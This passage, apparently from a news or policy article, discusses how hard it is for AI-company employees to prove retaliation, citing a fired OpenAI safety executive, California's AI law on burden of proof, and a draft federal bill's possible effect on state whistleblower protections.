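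Sayidali and colleagues also argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in cases like that of an OpenAI safety executive. The company fired her in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. California's AI law makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

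An employee may still need months and a good lawyer to win, and the model she was worried about could be on sale by then. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Wiblin describes it, could also weaken California's protection indirectly. If states could no longer require safety plans and incident reports, employees would have fewer violations of state law to report.
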